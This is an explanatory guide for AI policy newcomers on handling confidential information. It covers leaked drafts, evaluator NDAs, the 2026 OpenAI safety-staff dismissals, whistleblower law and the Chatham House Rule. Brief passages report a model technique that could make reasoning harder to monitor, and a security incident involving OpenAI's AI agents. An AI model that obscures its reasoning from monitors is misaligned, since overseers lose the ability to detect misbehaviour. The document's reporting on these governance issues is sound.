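Brookings' *Advice for new appointees to consider as they enter the Biden administration* recommends writing nothing you would be ashamed to see in the next day's newspaper. The expert can safely write "this threshold would miss a run split between two data centres", but not a joke about Lee's boss. But people who take this advice too far will move the useful discussion to the phone and leave no record for anybody to request.

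### What AI safety institutes tell one another

Governments also hold information that other governments want, including results from testing AI models. At the first meeting of their international network in 2024, AI safety institutes agreed to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves a lot to each institute's judgement. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share.

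If sharing something would be useful, the institute asks whether it contains a company's sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the network but might still tell a close ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

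| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons from running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, testing software such as Britain's Inspect |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results for released models |
| Withhold | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights |

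An institute should withhold certain results before a model's release, then decide case by case whether to share them afterwards. Sharing full details of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help another institute check their work, but it could also help a criminal draw out the same ability. Thurnherr also worries that companies will stop volunteering information if an institute shares it too widely. On the other hand, sharing standards could save institutes from repeating each other's work and make it harder for developers to move to whichever country has the weakest rules. Some repetition is useful, though, because a second institute may catch the first one's mistakes.

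This is an outside researcher's proposal, not an account of what the institutes do. The risk ratings are Thurnherr's own judgements, which Thurnherr expects to need frequent revision. Politics can also override any such scheme, as when the Trump administration temporarily asked developers not to give Britain's institute early access to their models.

### Leaked drafts in 2025 and 2026

Executive orders skip most of the stages that Lee's rule went through. The president can sign one without a public comment period, so outsiders may be able to read it in advance only if it leaks.

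In November 2025 reporters obtained a draft executive order that would direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. The six-page draft was labeled "deliberative" and "predecisional", according to FedScoop's *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption*. The White House dismissed discussion of unannounced orders as speculation, but critics were already attacking the text.

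Trump signed a revised version on 11 December. It called for a federal law that would override state AI laws, except in areas such as child safety and data centres. The draft had no such exceptions (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and its tone was more combative, according to Moore & Van Allen. The leak gave opponents, including some Republicans in Congress, three weeks to object to specific wording. Their objections may explain the changes, but DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) points out that Congress was then failing to pass its own limits on state AI laws, so the White House may have had other reasons.

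In May 2026 the White House prepared the order that set up its voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. It reportedly showed a draft to company representatives on a Tuesday evening and planned the signing for that Thursday (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning with industry concerns that voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing.

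Politico published the full draft the next day, PPC Land (2026) reports, so its publication cannot have caused the cancellation. Trump signed the order on 2 June. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days' access to a model before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

The leak helped the public check what the president had said. Trump had called the order a "blocker", but Tech Policy Press could point out that companies would not have had to submit anything. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole text, including a sentence that ruled out mandatory licensing. Before that, readers had relied on people such as the former federal official who described the draft anonymously in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive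 order focused on AI security*. Former officials who describe drafts anonymously risk their access and may make the administration warier of consulting their colleagues.

A leaked draft can also be out of date by the time people read it. On 10 November 2025 Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that a draft package of changes to EU digital law would not delay the AI Act. Nine days later the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). An analyst who had relied on the draft and told companies to expect no delay would have had to correct that advice within a fortnight.

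Two people who had seen another draft order, which would have created a self-regulatory body for AI companies, described it to a reporter for The Information. The order had already stalled by the time the article, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, appeared. None of this coverage identifies a leaker or describes a punishment, so the consequences for Lee and the expert are inferences from formal rules and from what practitioners say about trust.

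### Does closed consultation favour insiders?

Private consultation gives an advantage to people whom officials already know. 80,000 Hours tells job-seekers that government decisions often come out of informal conversations rather than formal processes. In May 2026, company representatives read the draft order before the public could, and some of its opponents could speak directly to the president. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played key parts in lobbying against it. Meanwhile, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters who wanted mandatory testing had sent the president a letter.

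Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the voluntary scheme was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but they object that it has no reliable process for settling disagreements. Without one, they argue, the government gets access to new models through back channels, on terms that vary from case to case. Private advice also hides influence. If Lee's expert persuades the department to change a threshold, nobody outside can ask who pays the expert or whether the advice was good.

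The usual reply is that officials need to test ideas in private. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court ordered the president to hand over tape recordings, but accepted that advisers who expect publicity will be less candid. An official who can only propose ideas in public may stick to safe ones, or find out too late that a threshold doesn't work. Advance notice can also defeat a rule's purpose, for example if a company ships its chips before an export ban takes effect.

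This is a good argument for protecting discussions among officials, and for letting Lee check a technical point with someone who has no stake in the answer. It is much less convincing once officials have shown a draft to companies that stand to gain or lose money, because secrecy then mostly prevents anyone else from lobbying. As a compromise modelled on OIRA's meeting log, departments could keep their drafts private until publication, then name the outsiders who had read them.

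## Confidential information from AI companies

AI companies protect confidential information mostly through contracts, which can cover everything an employee or outside tester learns on the job. They mark some documents "confidential", but they have no shared system like the government's classification levels. A newcomer may therefore know a company secret that was never marked, and has to work out which details the company would not want disclosed.

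### How outsiders learn company secrets

Before releasing a model, a company may let a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator test it for dangerous abilities. The testers learn that the model exists, roughly when it will come out, how it compares with its rivals and which safeguards fail. Competitors would want to know most of this, as would criminals in the case of the safeguards.

Auditors can see more, because they examine the company as well as the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's AI agents. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An investigator on a job like this may read internal messages and learn which employees made mistakes.

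Companies also consult academics and think-tank analysts about draft safety policies, planned releases and positions on bills. Sometimes they ask for an NDA, and sometimes only for a promise by email. An analyst who later wants to criticise the policy in public should base the criticism on the published version, even if an earlier draft would support the point better.

The least formal source of confidential information is a friend who works at an AI company. Suppose the friend mentions over dinner that a launch has slipped by a month because a safety test went badly. The friend could lose their job if the story spreads. Even a listener who has signed nothing may be liable to the company for passing on a trade secret that they know the speaker had no right to reveal, and anyone who trades shares on such news risks prosecution for insider dealing. The safest course is to repeat nothing and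 tell the friend so. If the test result sounds dangerous, the friend is in a much better position to report it than the newcomer, who knows only what came up at dinner.

### What the agreements cover

An NDA normally specifies what counts as confidential, who may see it, what they may use it for and how long they must keep it secret. It usually exempts information that is already public or that the recipient already knew. Some NDAs cover only documents marked confidential, while others cover anything a reasonable person would recognise as secret. An NDA may also forbid the signer to reveal that it exists, so an analyst who stops commenting on a company because of one cannot explain why.

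An evaluation agreement also sets terms such as how long the testers have access, how they must secure it and when they may publish. Few people would object to delaying publication while the company fixes a dangerous flaw. The company's right to review the report is more contentious, and it can take several forms.

| Company's right | What the company can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Point out errors, which the evaluator decides whether to correct | Publication may take longer |
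| Remove confidential details | Cut trade secrets, or instructions that would help an attacker | The company may call an embarrassing result confidential |
| Approve the report | Change or block any part of it | Readers cannot tell what is missing |

In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that its other published reports had not required this approval. Disclosing such a condition lets readers take it into account, although they still cannot see any changes the company made.

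Most evaluation agreements are private, so it is hard to know which terms are typical. Newcomers may never see the contract that binds them, because their employer signed it. They should ask whether they may publish an unfavourable result, reveal that the company asked for cuts, or warn a government about a serious danger. These points are much easier to negotiate before the tests begin than after the company has done badly in them.

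### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement that day, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

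All three were experienced company researchers, not newcomers to AI policy. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, was a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. Wang, who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, helped lead OpenAI's programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

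In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ. Korbak said on social media that the reason OpenAI gave, verbally but not in writing, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

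Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove it when Wang asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as Wang's own. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models "monitorable", meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot misbehaviour. The work required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, Balesni kept managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

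The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They had also heard rumours that someone had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

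They asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability and to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to restrict or end METR's work.

OpenAI replied on 9 October, saying of the dismissed researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, ABC News reports. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to communication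 with METR. It also said it had not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

More details came out later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes an investigation that began after the article about Astra. In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, reportedly with a setting that makes messages disappear. The company suspected them of passing on details of its model designs. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026)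 reports that the researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, though companies don't have to respond to such letters. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and urged Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

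In its October statements, OpenAI did not say what information it believed each person had shared, who had received it or which policies they had broken. The researchers' letter does not mention the Signal chats or describe the documents that Balesni edited. If the messages have disappeared, the researchers may be unable to prove what was in them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI punished a breach of confidence, dissent or both. The two sides also disagree about whether the policies were clear at the time. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies in force that summer.

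### What newcomers can learn about outside evaluators

The case matters to newcomers because many of them will work for an evaluator or a company that uses one. An agreement between two organisations usually covers a particular purpose and particular people, so a conversation that helps the investigation may still fall outside it. Newcomers may assume instead that a signed agreement lets staff talk freely. An employee who is unsure can email a manager: "I plan to send METR this summary on Thursday. Are you happy with that?" A written yes protects the employee much better than a general sense that senior people support the work.

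It is sensible to remove sensitive details from a document before sharing it, but the employee still needs permission, because the company may disagree about which details are sensitive. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but an employer may see them as an attempt to hide something.

Evaluators have responsibilities too. A newcomer at an evaluator may be pleased when a contact at the company shares more than the agreement requires, but the contact could lose their job for it. Asking "are you allowed to send me this?" may feel awkward, but it protects both the contact and the evaluator's access.

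Newcomers could easily learn too much caution from this case. If employees answer an investigator only through lawyers, the investigator will miss things that an engineer would have mentioned in passing. Korbak and colleagues argue that close communication was essential to building trust during the investigation, and that unclear rules will make the remaining staff afraid to speak. Clear written rules would reduce both problems, and OpenAI is better placed to write them than any employee or evaluator.

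### The disputes of 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety measures, sent to three outside researchers for comments after Aschenbrenner had removed anything that seemed sensitive. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and believed that this contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally led to the dismissal.

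A month later the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

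An NDA protects particular information, but a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and criticism based entirely on public facts. Former employees of AI companies are among the few people who can say from experience whether a company takes safety seriously, so the clause silenced some of the best-informed critics. Readers also could not tell whether a former employee had no criticism or was barred from voicing it.

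Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over risk-related criticism, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the letter.

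OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It later published its policy on raising concerns. These changes made it easier for employees to complain inside the company and to criticise it after leaving. But they did little to clarify what employees could discuss with outside experts, a question central to the dispute in 2026.

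Former employees can now speak more freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and posted warnings that about 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the warnings with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. A former employee can say "I think this company is moving too fast" without revealing a secret, but readers then have to trust that judgement.

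### When the law protects disclosure

No contract can stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But many of the risks that worry AI safety researchers don't involve illegal conduct. Newer rules and proposals are meant to protect people who report those risks too.

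| Law | Who it protects | Whom they may tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, through the EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, trainees and others who learn of a breach through their work | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
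| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress or managers | Introduced in May 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

SB 53 applies to companies whose models take the most computing power to train. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". That term roughly means the risk of a single incident in which AI contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company may not punish the employee for reporting such a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

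The protection covers only some employees, so an outside tester or a communications officer who finds the same evidence may have to rely on other laws. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to nonprofits such as METR. A safety researcher who takes a serious concern to the attorney general therefore has far more protection than one who tells a friend at a think tank. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not invoke SB 53 in their letter, and the law might not apply to conversations with outside researchers.

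The EU rules protect more people but cover only breaches of EU law. A worker can report directly to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. Workers can go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act within the deadline, usually three months. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 overrides any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

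Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and substantial dangers as well as lawbreaking. Someone who lost their job for making a report could get it back, along with double the pay they had missed. Employers could not use an NDA to remove these rights.

### The order in which to raise a concern

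Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California learns that the company released a model without running a safety test it had publicly promised. The engineer should start by writing down what happened, when, and how they know. They should not copy company files to a personal device, because this may break their contract even if their concern is right.

The engineer can then ask the manager responsible for the test. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, another team may have run the test under a different name. If the manager was involved in hiding the problem, the engineer can go straight to the hotline, the safety committee or the board. It is worth keeping a record of the report and any reply.

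If nobody investigates, or if the engineer fears retaliation, the next step is to see an independent lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test may violate the act, and the engineer could report it to the attorney general. The law does not require anyone to complain internally first. Going to Congress may bring attention but offers private employees less certain protection, and going to a journalist offers the least.

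This order is meant to solve the problem while revealing as little as possible. It also gives the company a chance to correct mistakes in the engineer's account. Its main weakness is that internal complaints take time and can identify the person who made them.

An employee of an outside evaluator would start with their own manager, who can read the agreement and raise the concern with the company. The newcomer from the earlier example, who heard about a bad test from a friend at dinner, has less information. They could encourage the friend to report it and help them find a lawyer, but shouldn't publish the story based on one conversation.

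### Can secrecy hide danger?

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four kinds of company practice that can keep evidence of risk from the people who need it.

A company can influence what research is done, for example by never running a test that might give a bad result. It can control who sees the findings, both inside and outside the company. It can affect how much people trust the evidence, perhaps by paying friendly experts or questioning a critic's competence. It can also avoid acknowledging a risk, for instance by treating each warning as too uncertain to act on. Whistleblowers can't fix all of these practices because only some involve keeping a secret, and if a company never ran a test, there are no results to leak.

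AI companies have been accused of similar behaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish negative findings about AI's economic effects, and that at least two employees had left as a result. The House Democrats' letter contains a more serious allegation. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the security incident, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and that executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. If this account is right, the employees used the internal channel correctly, but the channel failed.

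Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards, and a detailed description of a flaw may help someone exploit it. Spying is a realistic worry. In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, and pleaded not guilty. Rivals can also copy an idea that cost millions of dollars to develop. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that tolerates small leaks may weaken its position in court.

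Trust among staff is harder to measure but may matter as much for safety. Engineers, like officials, may be less candid if they expect publicity, and executives may respond to a leak by telling fewer people about the next problem. Leaks can also hurt the leaker's apparent allies. The dismissed researchers say the Astra article set back their negotiations.

These arguments justify keeping weights, technical designs and unfixed flaws secret. They are a much weaker reason to hide a model's failure on a safety test, since a company can usually report a failure without explaining how to reproduce it. They also don't justify keeping such information from a regulator who can protect it.

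Richard De George, a philosopher who wrote about engineers' duties in the 1980s, proposed a stricter test for going public. He thought an employee may do so if a product threatens serious harm and they have told their manager and tried every internal channel up to the board. They have a duty to do so only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm. The test guards against the unilateralist's curse and against someone exposing secrets because of a misunderstanding.

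The test may be too demanding for AI. The best evidence is often confidential, so an employee who follows the rules may have nothing convincing to show, and the harm may occur before the board next meets. The signatories of the 2024 open letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. But an employee sees only part of what a company knows, and cannot undo a disclosure if they turn out to be wrong. The case for telling a regulator is stronger than the case for telling the public, because a regulator can check the claim first.

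Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven kinds of policy that would make such disclosures less necessary or less risky. They include moving risk assessments outside the company, limiting what it may treat as confidential, protecting people who report risks, requiring certain experiments and expanding legal privileges. Expanded privileges could make companies more willing to investigate their own failures honestly, if they knew opponents could not use the findings in court. Because this would protect some secrets, a regulator would still need access to the findings.

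## The Chatham House Rule and other rules for quoting people

Newcomers to AI policy hear a lot of sensitive information in meetings without signed contracts or documents marked confidential. The host sets the terms for repeating what people say, often by announcing that the meeting is "under the Chatham House Rule", named after a London think tank that studies international affairs.

Under Chatham House's current wording of the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received", but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant. Any organisation can use the Rule for all or part of a meeting.

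Chatham House adopted the Rule in 1927 and revised it in 1992 and 2002. A copy from Chatham House (2001) also forbade participants to say that they had heard the information at one of the institute's meetings. The current wording has no such ban, so an analyst can write "at a recent workshop, one participant argued that the threshold was too high". But older versions still circulate. *The Chatham House Rule*, on the website of the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, tells participants not to disclose that the information came from the meeting, so it is worth checking which version a host has in mind. There is only one Rule, although people often say "Chatham House Rules".

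### Common mistakes

The Rule lets people use what they heard at a meeting when they write a briefing, an article or a social media post, provided that nobody can tell who said it. Some newcomers mistakenly think it forbids them to repeat anything. When Chatham House wants stricter secrecy, it holds a meeting off the record instead.

Others leave out the speaker's name but give the employer, as in "someone from Anthropic told us", which the Rule also forbids. It protects people who attended but never spoke, so telling outsiders who was there can break it even if nothing about the discussion is revealed. Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), which reprints Chatham House's answers to common questions for an industry conference, explains that the list of participants must stay among the participants. A host may sometimes need to name speakers to publicise a meeting, but nobody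 should then link a speaker to a particular remark.

Not every closed meeting is under the Rule, and Chatham House uses it for only a small proportion of its own meetings. Under Chatham House's code of conduct for members (2024), organisers should make clear from the start whether the Rule applies, and read it out or send it to everyone in advance. Anyone may ask about it during the meeting. A newcomer who forgot to ask should check with the host afterwards and keep quiet about the discussion until the host replies.

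The Rule doesn't cancel other obligations. Someone who has signed an NDA with a company is still bound by it if the company's representative discusses the same secrets at a workshop, and an embargo on a draft report still applies if the host hands out copies.

### What journalists mean by "background" and "off the record"

Reporters have their own terms for how they may use what a source tells them. The table gives common meanings.

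| Term | Can the listener publish the information? | How can they describe the source? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | By name |
| Background | Yes | In agreed words, such as "a senior government official" |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | Only in words that don't reveal the person or their employer |
| Deep background | Yes | Often not at all |
| Off the record | No | Not at all |

Journalists define these terms differently, especially those between "on the record" and "off the record". The online encyclopedia article *Chatham House Rule*, from Citizendium, treats deep background as essentially the same as the Rule. But the Associated Press uses "deep background" for information that a reporter may publish without attributing it to any source, even an anonymous one, whereas the Rule allows attribution to "one participant". The Rule also protects everybody in the room, while an agreement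 with a reporter usually protects only the source.

"Off the record" can cause more trouble. Some people use it when they only want to keep their name out of the article. A reporter may think it means they can't publish the remark but can ask other people about it, and might then phone the source's boss to confirm it.

The safest approach is to agree on terms in plain words before saying anything sensitive. A congressional aide could say, "You can use this, but please call me 'a congressional aide' and don't mention the committee." Reporters generally don't feel bound by conditions that a source adds afterwards.

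### How a description can identify someone

Suppose Jordan Lee, the imaginary official who works on chip exports, attends a workshop of 20 people under the Rule. Three other officials are there, along with six company employees and ten researchers. Lee says the department will probably lower the computing threshold in a draft rule. A junior analyst writes this note for colleagues who weren't there:

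*An official working on chip exports said the department will probably lower the threshold. A lawyer at a cloud company warned that this would drive customers abroad.*

The analyst has left out the names, but can check the note by counting how many people in the room each description fits.

| Description | People it fits |
|---|---|
| One participant | 20 |
| A company employee | 6 |
| A government official | 4 |
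| A lawyer at a cloud company | 2 |
| An official working on chip exports | 1 |

"An official working on chip exports" identifies Lee as surely as a name would, while "a government official" looks much safer because it fits four people. Privacy researchers call this k-anonymity, where k is the smallest number of people a description could fit.

Counting is not enough, because some readers know more than others. If Lee's boss approved the trip and sees "a government official" in the note, the boss will think of Lee first. The information itself can also identify the speaker, as in the analyst's earlier email about Lee. "One participant said the department will lower the threshold" still points to Lee.

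The analyst therefore has to change what the note reveals as well as how it describes the speakers:

*Participants discussed whether the threshold would change. One warned that a lower threshold would drive cloud customers abroad.*

This version protects Lee, but colleagues no longer learn what the department is likely to do, or that the warning came from a company with money at stake. If those details matter, the analyst can ask each speaker, "May I tell my team this, and how should I describe you?" Replacing "one participant" with "several participants" would hide Lee better, but it would be false.

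Readers can also identify a speaker by combining details that seem harmless on their own. One attendee might post the date of the workshop, another might quote the speaker's favourite phrase, and a third might mention that only one person from the department came.

Hosts can reduce this risk by limiting what they write down. RFF's *Chatham House Rule* describes how Resources for the Future, an environmental think tank, runs such events. The think tank limits emails containing agendas and speaker lists because people could forward them. It records confidential meetings only to help with note-taking, and its notes omit speakers' names and affiliations, whether a person or an AI tool writes them. Many AI note-takers label speakers automatically, so a newcomer who leaves one running may create the record the host wanted to avoid.

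### What happens to people who break the Rule

The Rule has no legal force of its own. Chatham House explained in 2001 that some organisations using it have no sanctions, so it depends on people seeing it as "morally binding". Hosts that do punish a breach mostly do so by exclusion, the same sanction that enforces other unwritten norms in AI policy.

Chatham House has an unusually detailed procedure for handling complaints. Under its members' code, at least two senior staff review a complaint and decide whether an apology or a warning letter would settle it. In a serious case, the chief executive can end someone's membership immediately, which also bars them from the building and from events. The member then has 21 working days to appeal. Chatham House can also exclude guests who break the Rule from future events.

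The code applies only to Chatham House's own events. Other hosts set their own penalties, if they have any. Continuity Forum's *The Chatham House Rule explained*, for example, warns that anyone who breaks the Rule will be shut out of all the group's later meetings.

Excluding people who break the Rule works only if the host can find out who they are. When an unattributed remark turns up in a newsletter, any of 20 people may have passed it on, and the host may blame the wrong one. The threat of exclusion also means little to someone who is leaving the field or never expected another invitation. Hosts have little reason to publicise a breach, so it is hard to know how often people break the Rule.

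### A speech that moved the euro

Following the Rule can also cause problems. On the evening of 18 May 2015, Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, spoke at a conference in London organised by two research centres and the Swiss National Bank. The speech, *How binding is the zero lower bound?* (2015), was mainly about how far interest rates could fall below zero. But Cœuré also told the audience that the ECB would buy slightly more bonds in May and June, because trading is thin from mid-July to August.

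The ECB meant to publish the speech that evening but didn't until the next morning. According to ForexLive's *Traders pissed off as Coeure ECB speech delivered in private* (2015), a spokesman blamed "an internal procedural error" for the delay and said the speech was under the Chatham House Rule and would not normally have been published. The speech moved the euro by 170 pips, or about 1.7 US cents. Hedge fund managers had heard it first, as ForexLive's *EU ombudsman will get answers from ECB on leaked Coeure speech* (2015) reports, and traders who had not been invited were furious.

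The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigated complaints against EU institutions, asked the bank for an explanation. In its reply, the ECB (2015) argued that anyone could already have seen the change in its weekly figures. Those published on 11 and 18 May, before the speech, showed purchases of €13.7 billion a week, up from €10 billion the week before. The bank said board members do not use private events to disclose market-sensitive information, and promised extra checks to make sure speeches came out on time.

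This is only a partial defence. The figures showed that the bank was buying faster, but not why it was doing so or that it planned to continue through June. If traders had already worked this out, the speech should not have moved the euro so much.

A listener who traded on the speech overnight would not have broken the Rule, because it lets participants use what they hear, but might have broken the law on insider dealing. The Rule protects speakers but not people who weren't in the room. An official about to tell a private audience something valuable should therefore ask whether everyone else ought to hear it at the same time. This applies as much to a planned limit on chip exports as to bond purchases.

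### Does anonymity make people more candid?

The main argument for the Rule is that people speak more freely when nobody can quote them by name. They can test an idea or disagree with their employer without worrying about their reputation. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. When every seat is filled, 19 policymakers take part in its meetings: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks.

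Staff had recorded the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that no other record survived once the minutes were finished. In October 1993, while the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

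The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this using 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. They looked at disagreement in discussion as well as in formal votes, because members often argue against a proposal and then vote for it. After the change, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. An earlier working paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reported this effect for both current interest rates and the committee's signals about future policy.

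Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs of transparency. They counted words, questions and numbers in the transcripts, and used a statistical model to sort the discussion into topics. Their main analysis covers the 19 members serving at the time of the change, from four years before it to four years after.

They also compared members by experience. Someone with a long record has less to prove, so publicity should affect newer members more. The table covers the part of each meeting where members debated what to do about interest rates. All figures are percentages of the average before the change.

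| What they counted | Average change | Extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

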